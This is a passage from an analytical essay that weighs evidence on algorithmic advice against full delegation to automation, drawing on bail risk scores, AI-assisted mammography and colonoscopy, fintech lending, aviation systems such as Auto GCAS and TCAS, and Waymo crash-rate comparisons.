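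### What changed in Dane County, and what did not

In the full trial, the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% without it. The rate of new offences hardly differed, at 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without. Danser and colleagues also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

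Besides the weakness of the score, they suggest that the type of bail may have had little effect on how defendants behaved. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of them. If so, even a perfect prediction could have prevented few offences. A court might therefore gain more from changing what it does with risky defendants, for example by sending reminders or offering treatment, than from identifying them more accurately.

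The printout seemed to reduce noise. Greiner and colleagues found in the interim data that the type and amount of bail varied significantly less among defendants whose commissioner had the printout. The groups were otherwise alike, so differences between their cases are unlikely to explain this. But some of the lost variation may have reflected relevant differences between defendants.

In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), a county manager, announced that all eligible defendants would receive the assessment from January 2020. The final report, which found no benefit to defendants or public safety, came four years later.

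Results with the same score were more encouraging in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time and had already been using a different risk score, so the study doesn't show that the new score alone caused the improvement.

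### Kentucky: the same prediction with a new recommendation

A printout like Dane County's contains both a prediction and a recommendation, and a judge may respond to either. Kentucky introduced the prediction first. Its judges, who usually set bail over the telephone, were already told whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a state law added a recommendation to release everyone at low or moderate risk without money bail. The risk calculation stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

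*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after a law began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, served as the comparison group. Release without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants. The percentage increase was similar among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, who closely resembled those just above it.

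The judges had received no new information about risk, so better prediction cannot explain the change. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can point out that the legislature recommended release. Her results are consistent with this, but also with judges deferring to the legislature out of respect for the law, or preferring not to have to give a reason. All three explanations imply that the wording of advice can matter as much as the quality of the prediction behind it.

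The recommendation also widened a racial disparity. Black defendants benefited less from it than white defendants with the same risk scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. If the rule had decided cases directly, everyone with the same score would have received the same decision and this gap could not have arisen, but any racial bias in the scores themselves would have remained.

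### Virginia: advice that faded

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score into the sentencing of non-violent offenders to divert low-risk people from prison. The score was advisory, and judges still decided the sentence. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people with higher scores began to receive longer sentences and people with lower scores shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending.

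One reason was that judges often overrode the score for young defendants. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so it raised their risk scores, but many judges regard it as a reason for mercy. Treating this leniency as a mistake would be another case of omitted payoff bias. Other overrides are harder to defend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, departures from the advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

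Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so the results don't account for information that judges had but the score left out.

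The score's influence on judges declined over the years, whereas growing automation bias should have increased it. An evaluation in a tool's first year may therefore overstate the tool's lasting effect.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Courts did not let software make decisions on its own. The strongest evidence so far that software can successfully control part of a medical task comes from the Swedish MASAI trial.

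European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which software first rated each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still read every scan and decided which women to call back.

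Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that this procedure cut the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms were only slightly more common with AI, at 1.5% of women compared with 1.4%.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily an improvement. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include cancers that the readers missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. If screening protected women less when only one person read their scans, interval cancers should have increased.

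Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's preset standard for being no worse than two radiologists, but did not show that the new procedure prevents interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of all the cancers found by the end of follow-up in the AI group, compared with 73.8% in the control group.

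It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier, but others might never have become dangerous. Twenty-three of the 76 were still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, and doctors cannot reliably tell which of those will spread. Researchers will need longer follow-up to learn whether the procedure saves lives.

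The trial supports replacing the second reader on scans that the software classifies as low-risk. It does not support removing radiologists altogether, because it tested one software product in one part of Sweden and radiologists made the final decision on every scan. Medicine is also a favourable setting for handing judgement to AI, since a scan contains most of what the reader needs to know.

### Doctors who return to working without AI

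A different concern in colonoscopy is that doctors who get used to AI may become worse without it. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI advises by highlighting suspicious areas on the screen in real time. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors then worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. In these, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three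 months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if the AI caused it. Such an effect would fit Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, although three months is a very short time for an expert to lose a skill. Perhaps the doctors mainly lost the habit of searching for adenomas without prompts, as the students in Skitka's experiments seem to have done, rather than the ability to spot them.

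Critics have pointed out that the study was observational and that more than the AI changed. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the introduction to 1,382 after it, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. The study's figures give these objections some support. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. A loss of unaided skill does not readily explain that drop, whereas a busier schedule or healthier patients would explain lower detection both with and without the AI.

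The study therefore justifies testing for skill loss but doesn't prove it. In a stronger study, researchers would randomly choose which doctors get the AI, then test all of them without it at intervals. The answer matters to hospitals because software fails and doctors move to clinics that don't have it.

### Automated lending to Black-owned firms

Neither hospital study can show whether removing a person from a decision also removes a disparity between groups. The Paycheck Protection Program, an American loan programme during the COVID-19 pandemic, came closer to testing this. Private lenders issued government-guaranteed loans to small firms. Lenders faced almost no risk of losing money if a firm failed, so they had little financial reason to judge creditworthiness, but they still chose which firms to serve.

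Some banks had employees process the applications. Financial technology companies (fintechs) mostly used software, which in effect decided many applications without individual human judgement. Sabrina Howell, Theresa Kuchler and colleagues studied millions of these loans in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024). In an earlier version, they reported that 17.4% of borrowers got their loan from a fintech, and that Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely to do so than other firms of the same kind in the same ZIP code.

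That pattern alone does not show that bank employees discriminated. Black business owners might have preferred to apply online, or might have lacked a relationship with a bank when many banks served their own customers first. Automation also makes small loans cheaper to process and lets a lender reach areas where it has no branch. Both would help Black-owned firms, which tend to be smaller, even if no employee was biased.

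Howell and colleagues report two further findings that these explanations do not fully cover. The difference between fintechs and small banks was larger in places with more racial animus, measured by sources such as surveys and internet searches. When small banks automated their own processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose, and it rose more where animus was high. The second finding is more persuasive because it comes from comparing the same banks before and after the change. However, banks chose when to automate, and some may have decided to seek new kinds of customer at the same time. The researchers attribute the effect to smaller loans and wider reach as well as to the removal of human bias.

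Another possible explanation is that fintechs lent more freely to everyone because they checked less. John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, found signs of fraud much more often in fintech loans than in traditional banks' loans. Howell and colleagues conclude that differences in fraud cannot fully account for their results. Even if they are right, removing a person from a decision may remove a useful check as well as a prejudice.

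Ordinary lending is also a harder test because a lender must predict from past records who will repay. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than others who posed the same risk to the lender. For mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at fintechs as at other lenders. Automation seems more likely to reduce a disparity when it applies a simple eligibility rule than when it sets a price from past data.

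### Why results for advice do not carry over to delegation

In the Dane County trial, commissioners agreed with the algorithm's recommendation about 6 percentage points more often when they saw it. If seeing it led no one to decide against it, the advice changed about 6 decisions in every 100. Letting the algorithm decide would have changed about 30 in every 100. The trial found that advice had no detectable effect on accuracy, but because the advice changed so few decisions, delegation could still have done much better or much worse than the commissioners. Only the separate comparison with the score alone suggests that delegation would have been worse, at least at the harsh setting the county used.

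An AI system's performance on its own also doesn't show how well people will decide with its advice, because they may reject the advice in the wrong cases, as most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did. But people advised by AI can also do better than the AI alone. For example, a Swedish radiologist who dismisses the software's mark on a harmless scar prevents a false alarm that the software alone would have raised.

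People also behave differently when a machine advises them. Kentucky's judges became more lenient without learning anything new about risk, and the Polish doctors may have searched less carefully. These effects would disappear under full delegation, because judges would have no reputation to protect in individual cases and doctors would no longer do the searching, but other effects would replace them. For instance, a defence lawyer who could no longer persuade anyone at the hearing might challenge the recorded facts instead. An organisation can learn how an algorithm performs as the decision-maker only by letting it decide some real cases, which courts have not done.

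## Accident statistics from aviation

Airlines have gone further than courts in replacing human judgement. Computers have overruled pilots on passenger flights since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988. Four functions now limit, instruct or replace the pilot: flight-envelope protection, automatic ground-collision avoidance, collision-avoidance orders and emergency autoland. Aviation also provides clearer evidence than courts do, because nobody disputes whether an aircraft crashed.

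### Flight-envelope protection

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. If a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the airflow breaks away and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. If an Airbus pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the wing reaches only the steepest angle the computers treat as safe. The computers also cap the bank angle and the load on the airframe.

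The pilot cannot override these limits in normal operation. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls become heavier near the limits, but the pilot can still exceed them by pushing or pulling harder.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* sorts jets into generations. Generation 3, which dates from 1980, has electronic displays and navigation computers. Generation 4 adds fly-by-wire and envelope protection, and its rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91% lower than Generation 3's.

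Airbus sells generation 4 aircraft, and its jets made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. The 91% figure is also based on averages over each generation's whole time in service. A larger share of generation 4's flights took place in recent years, after training, regulation and airlines' safety practices had improved, and Airbus also credits those changes.

Comparing both generations over the same ten years removes most of this problem. The figures below are fatal accidents per million flights in the decade to 2025. The middle row was calculated by subtraction.

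| | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| All other causes | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Luck is unlikely to explain the zero fatal loss-of-control accidents. Generation 4 aircraft have made 293 million flights, probably about half of them in this decade. At generation 3's rate, they would have had about nine such accidents.

But the rate for other causes also halved, and envelope protection does little to prevent most of those accidents. Newer aircraft may have better engines or fly for better-run airlines. If the same advantages halved loss-of-control accidents, they would account for half of the fall from 0.06 to zero, leaving the other half to envelope protection. The lifetime averages suggest a smaller share for envelope protection. Fatal accidents in which an aircraft left the runway fell by 60% between the generations, so a general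 improvement of that size would explain 60 of the 91 percentage points.

On this reasoning, envelope protection accounts for between a third and a half of the fall. Even so, it would have prevented more than three-quarters of the loss-of-control accidents that remained after the general improvement. The estimate may be too low, because Airbus also credits fly-by-wire and energy-management systems with some of the fall in runway accidents.

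Airbus also leaves out accidents that investigators have not yet classified. One is a June 2025 crash that killed 260 people after a Boeing 787, a generation 4 aircraft, lost engine thrust. The crash may not count as loss of control, but generation 4's total rate of 0.04 represents only about six accidents, so adding one would raise the rate noticeably.

The generations also do not separate aircraft with automation from aircraft without it. Generation 3 includes the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after software pushed their noses down. Envelope protection depends on working sensors, and Air France 447 lost it when ice blocked the aircraft's speed probes.

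### Why the F-16's rescue system waits

Envelope protection operates throughout a flight, whereas the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control only moments before the aircraft would crash. Shapiro describes how it works in *Point of Recovery*. The system finds the aircraft's position by GPS, predicts its path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a 5-G climb and then returns control. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

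In one case Shapiro describes, a student fainted during a turn of more than 8 G. His jet fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. He was less than four seconds from death when the system pulled the aircraft up.

In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an earlier laboratory count. The system has already exceeded the Air Force's prediction that it would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

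Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that reacted early would interrupt many safe dives. Suppose that the pilot is unconscious in one of 10,000 steep dives. Five seconds before the last point at which a pull-up would work, 300 of the conscious pilots might still be diving, planning to pull up shortly. Half a second before that point, only two might be. The system would make 300 false interventions for each life saved if it acted at the earlier time, compared with two if it acted at the later time.

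Waiting also removes the main theoretical objection to replacing a person, which is that the person may have information the computer lacks. Early in a dive, only the pilot knows whether it is deliberate. By the last half-second, that knowledge makes almost no difference because hardly any plan could justify continuing. The designers built this restraint into the system's priorities, which are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions, in that order.

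Because the system waits before pulling up, the pull-up must work the first time. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were representative, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2%.

Each credited rescue is fairly convincing, since an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would almost certainly have died. But a count of rescues doesn't show how many equipped aircraft still crashed, or how the crash rate per flying hour changed. Missing data on flying hours also helped to delay the system. It worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study he was given left out flying hours. After adding them, he concluded that the technology addressed more than three-quarters of deaths in fighter aircraft.

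### How often pilots obey collision-avoidance orders

Airliners carry a system called TCAS to prevent mid-air collisions. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will pass. If they are likely to come too close, it issues an instruction to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their instructions so that the aircraft move apart. In most aircraft the pilot has to carry out the instruction, and in the 2002 Überlingen collision one crew followed an air traffic controller's contrary instruction instead.

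Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used radar data from 12 months of traffic over the busiest part of Europe to check whether pilots followed orders from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. At three points in time, they compared each aircraft's rate of climb or descent with the rate the order required.

| Seconds after the order | Orders assessed | Followed | Response too weak | Opposite | Excessive |
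|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| 12 | 875 | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| 16 | 706 | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |

The 8-second figures overstate how often pilots disobeyed. The international standard allows a pilot five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs about three more to reach the required rate of descent. Pilots who responded exactly as trained could therefore be counted as disobeying. Many of the "opposite" responses probably came from aircraft that had not yet stopped climbing or descending, which would explain why their share halved four seconds later.

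The later figures have a different weakness, because each row includes only orders that lasted that long. Pilots who respond well may end the conflict sooner, which would leave a higher share of poor responses in the 16-second group. Even so, it is worrying that after 16 seconds pilots had correctly followed only 14% of orders to climb and 23% of orders to descend.

Pilots describe themselves as more obedient. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports that 3,800 surveyed pilots from 95 countries had not followed 15% of orders. The most common reason, given in 45% of these cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. This private information is an unreliable guide to safety because a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time.

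In the same radar data, aircraft passed further apart vertically when pilots followed the order correctly, so disobeying it reduced safety on average. The Airbus autopilots that fly the manoeuvre themselves might do better, but the study did not compare aircraft with and without that function.

Accident counts cannot show how many collisions TCAS prevents, because mid-air collisions between airliners are rare. The system gives no climb or descend orders close to the ground, where an airliner and a military helicopter collided in January 2025, killing 67 people.

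### Computing the best order in advance

Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had a computer calculate the best instruction for each situation in advance.

They described each situation with a few numbers, including the height difference between the two aircraft, how fast each was climbing or descending, the time until they would be close horizontally, and the order currently in force. They also specified how likely each situation was to lead to each of the others one second later, allowing for pilots who respond late. They assigned a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing or changing an order.

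The computer then works backwards from the moment the aircraft meet. At that moment the cost is 1 if they are too close and 0 if they are not. For each earlier second, it chooses the order a that gives the lowest expected cost J in situation s:

J(s, t) = min over a of [c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′, t − 1)]

Here t is the number of seconds left, c(a) is the cost of order a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that situation s′ comes next. The sum is the average future cost, assuming the system makes the best choice at every later second. The results go into a large table, and in flight the system looks up the current situation.

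Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 1 to a collision and 0.01 to an order. If the risk of collision is 0.3% without an order and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 0.003 for staying silent and 0.011 for issuing the order, so the system stays silent. If the risks are 3% and 0.2%, the expected penalties are 0.03 and 0.012, so it issues the order. Because the calculation includes the option of giving an order later, the system can wait when waiting adds little risk, much as Auto GCAS does.

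The developers reported that the system produced fewer collisions and fewer unnecessary orders in simulations than TCAS. The optimisation still relies on human judgement, because people chose the penalties, and the table is only as good as its assumptions about how pilots and aircraft behave.

### The first real emergency autoland

Garmin's Autoland, made for small aircraft, can replace the pilot completely. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach, lands and stops the aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can activate by itself.

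Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, lost cabin pressure and landed near Denver. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the FAA, the US aviation regulator, as saying that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control.

Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) reports the operator's statement that both pilots remained conscious and capable throughout. Early reports had suggested that the crew had lost consciousness. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged.

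The landing therefore shows that Autoland can complete an emergency flight, but not that it saved two people who would otherwise have died. The pilots could have intervened, so in practice they had a veto. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would still have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. The evidence for trusting Autoland still comes mainly from testing.

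### What "human error" percentages leave out

Supporters of automation often argue that people cause most accidents. The best-known figure comes from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, which reported in 2015 that drivers were the "critical reason" for about 94% of the crashes in a national survey. Many people have taken this to mean that driverless cars could prevent 94% of crashes.

NHTSA's term, "critical reason", has a narrower meaning. Researchers assigned one to each crash, usually the last failure in the chain of events, and the agency warned that this was not necessarily the cause. If a driver misjudges a badly designed, unlit bend, the critical reason is the driver's misjudgement, although a better road could have prevented the crash.

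Accident records omit the failures that people catch, so even if investigators identified the causes of every accident correctly, the records would not show what would happen if a machine took over. Suppose equipment fails on 1,000 flights, and the pilots handle the failure on 990 but make a mistake and crash on the other ten. Investigators could truthfully attribute all ten crashes to human error, but if a machine that could not handle these failures replaced the pilots, all 1,000 flights would crash.

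Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA made this argument about real pilots in 2019. They pointed out that the industry closely studies people's rare failures but collects little data on how they routinely keep flights safe. They cited an estimate that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. At that rate, crews would have handled malfunctions on about 7 million of the 35.2 million jet flights in 2025, a year with four fatal accidents, including the unclassified one. Most malfunctions are minor, but nobody knows how many would have ended badly without a pilot, and the case for replacing pilots depends on that number.

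Mapes's figures were more useful because they identified a specific failure, pilots reacting too late or not at all. Auto GCAS corrects only that failure and leaves the pilot to handle everything else. Attributing a large share of accidents to "human error" is a much better argument for a machine that prevents particular errors than for removing the person.

### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps. The European regulator EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined a large survey, interviews, earlier research and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They concluded that nobody can currently show that it would be as safe.

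A second pilot detects problems that instruments miss. In one simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as accurate as a second pilot, especially when someone is only partly impaired. A colleague can notice sweating or odd decisions and ask what is wrong.

The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Accident statistics do not record routine corrections like this one.

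The other pilot also takes time to wake fully, as grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, and people are poor judges of when their own has passed. In one set of experiments, most participants had difficulty following a rule that the newly woken pilot should wait before helping. The proposed periods of flying alone last up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots need a toilet break a little more than every two hours on average.

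Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire about equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period, and the experiment on sleep found no effect of grogginess on their performance. But the experiment had few participants, and the woken pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire began. The study also does not rule out that a better cockpit could make single-pilot cruising safe, because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all their planned systems.

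Flight records could not show before approval that a new arrangement was as safe as flying with two pilots. Jets with two pilots had about 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights in 2025. To show with 95% confidence that the new arrangement was no worse, airlines would need about 33 million flights without a fatal accident, nearly a year of the world's jet traffic.

EASA now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology for flights with two pilots, and would consider smaller crews only if the technology is shown to be beneficial. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* quotes the agency as saying that single-pilot operations are "not foreseeable in the next decade". The pilots' federation IFALPA opposes them altogether. It has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, just as manufacturers on the other side have an interest in sales,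 but its objections largely match the study's findings.

### Approving systems that learn

Engineers specified the rules for these four functions or, for ACAS X, the model and the penalties for bad outcomes. None of the four learned its behaviour from data. Regulators normally approve such software by checking that each written requirement can be traced to particular code and that tests confirm the result. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement. Aviation's safety record therefore supports carefully specified automation much more than it supports learned systems.

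Researchers have tried to narrow this gap using a version of ACAS X for drones. They trained small neural networks to imitate its table using far less memory, then proved mathematically that the networks obeyed certain rules. The proofs cover only the rules that someone thought to write down, and the method becomes much harder to apply as networks grow.

Aviation regulators are still working out what to require of AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The second kind is harder to approve because the system soon changes from the version that was tested. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on its first detailed proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation.

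Air traffic control has weaker safeguards. Writing for allAfrica in August 2026, the aviation-law researcher Cindy Hendrikse reports that no explicit international standard requires national regulators to certify automated or AI systems for controlling traffic. South Africa follows the international standards and does not require this certification either, and its regulator reports a shortage of technical inspectors. Hendrikse also surveyed controllers from several countries, including the United States, Britain and South Africa. They said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none of them knew how their own operations were already using it.

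## Crash statistics from driverless cars and trains

Garmin's Autoland replaces a pilot only in an emergency, but driverless taxis operate all day without a driver, which makes them the largest measured case of full delegation. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Remote staff can still give a car more information when it has trouble interpreting its surroundings.

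### Building a fair comparison

Researchers compare a driverless fleet's crashes per mile with a human rate, called the human benchmark. The benchmark has to come from the same kind of driving. Suppose people have two injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and eight downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. The city average is then 3.2, but a driverless taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 6.8. Waymo adjusts its benchmark this way and includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways.

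A fair comparison between automated cars and human drivers must count the same kinds of crashes for both. American regulators require companies to report their automated cars' crashes, and until June 2025 this included almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers report far less, and by one federal estimate, more than half of all crashes and about a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

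Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes by raising the human figure. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, every 68 in police records stand for 100 real ones. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) lowered the driverless cars' figure instead. The three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and, leaving aside the cost of damaged sensors, judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. These judgements are subjective, but official records give them some support, mentioning police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

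A simpler mistake is to count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless taxis. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi company counts its own cars, so the human benchmark must count vehicles too. Otherwise the taxis will look up to twice as dangerous as they are, compared with human drivers.

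### What the counts show

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. They found significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag deployments and serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark predicted. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes with other vehicles were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than the benchmark in any of the 11 crash types examined.

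The table compares Waymo's latest release, which uses the same general method, with the IIHS study of about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Rates are per million miles.

| Source and measure | Waymo cars | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, crashes a person would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
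| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers has grown with each recent release. It was 92% over the 170.7 million miles to December 2025, and 94% by March 2026 (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). The percentages imply that Waymo's total was about three such crashes in both December and June, while the number expected of human drivers rose from 38 to 58. Waymo therefore added none over 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20.

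This reduction may turn out to be smaller. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report in time, so later releases may add to the three counted so far. Allowing only for chance, a count this small is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere between about 85% and 99%.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap between 68% and 95% arises because the two figures count different kinds of crashes. Waymo's cars are better at avoiding severe crashes than minor ones, so a measure that includes minor crashes shows a smaller improvement. The figures also cover different periods, as the IIHS study ends in 2024.

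The two injury figures, 81% and 82%, agree less closely than they seem to. Waymo's benchmark and the crash rate it gives for its own cars are both about two and a half times as high as the IIHS figures. Waymo counts every alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues dropped cases such as a person who complained of pain and then left. Waymo also raises the human total to account for unreported crashes. Without this correction, its 82% would fall to about 74%. The 95% figure uses no such correction.

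The choice of streets matters most in San Francisco. The IIHS benchmark there is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.9, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards the dense streets its cars use. Measured against the wider urban areas, Waymo had 35% fewer reportable crashes in San Francisco, 76% fewer in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles. The 35% figure probably understates the reduction, but it is useful to anyone who distrusts the company's weighting.

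According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. This figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with the 1.9 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The true rate could have been between about an eighth of the human rate and nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

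The IIHS study uses an independent method, but it relies partly on crash reports that Waymo must file and mileage that Waymo chooses to publish.

### Empty cars and sudden stops

In the IIHS crash sample, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the effect of empty cars on injury rates in crashes serious enough to compare with police records. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

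Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent. Empty seats therefore cannot explain most of the reduction. However, total miles may be the wrong unit, because some are driven without passengers. If half of a fleet's miles were driven empty between passengers, an 82% reduction per mile would be only a 64% reduction per mile with a passenger aboard.

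Some people also suspect that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause other drivers to hit them. In Denver in August 2026, a driver ran into a stopped car and pushed it into an empty Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that both drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason. Waymo said its car had yielded to a pedestrian, and police cited the rear driver for following too closely.

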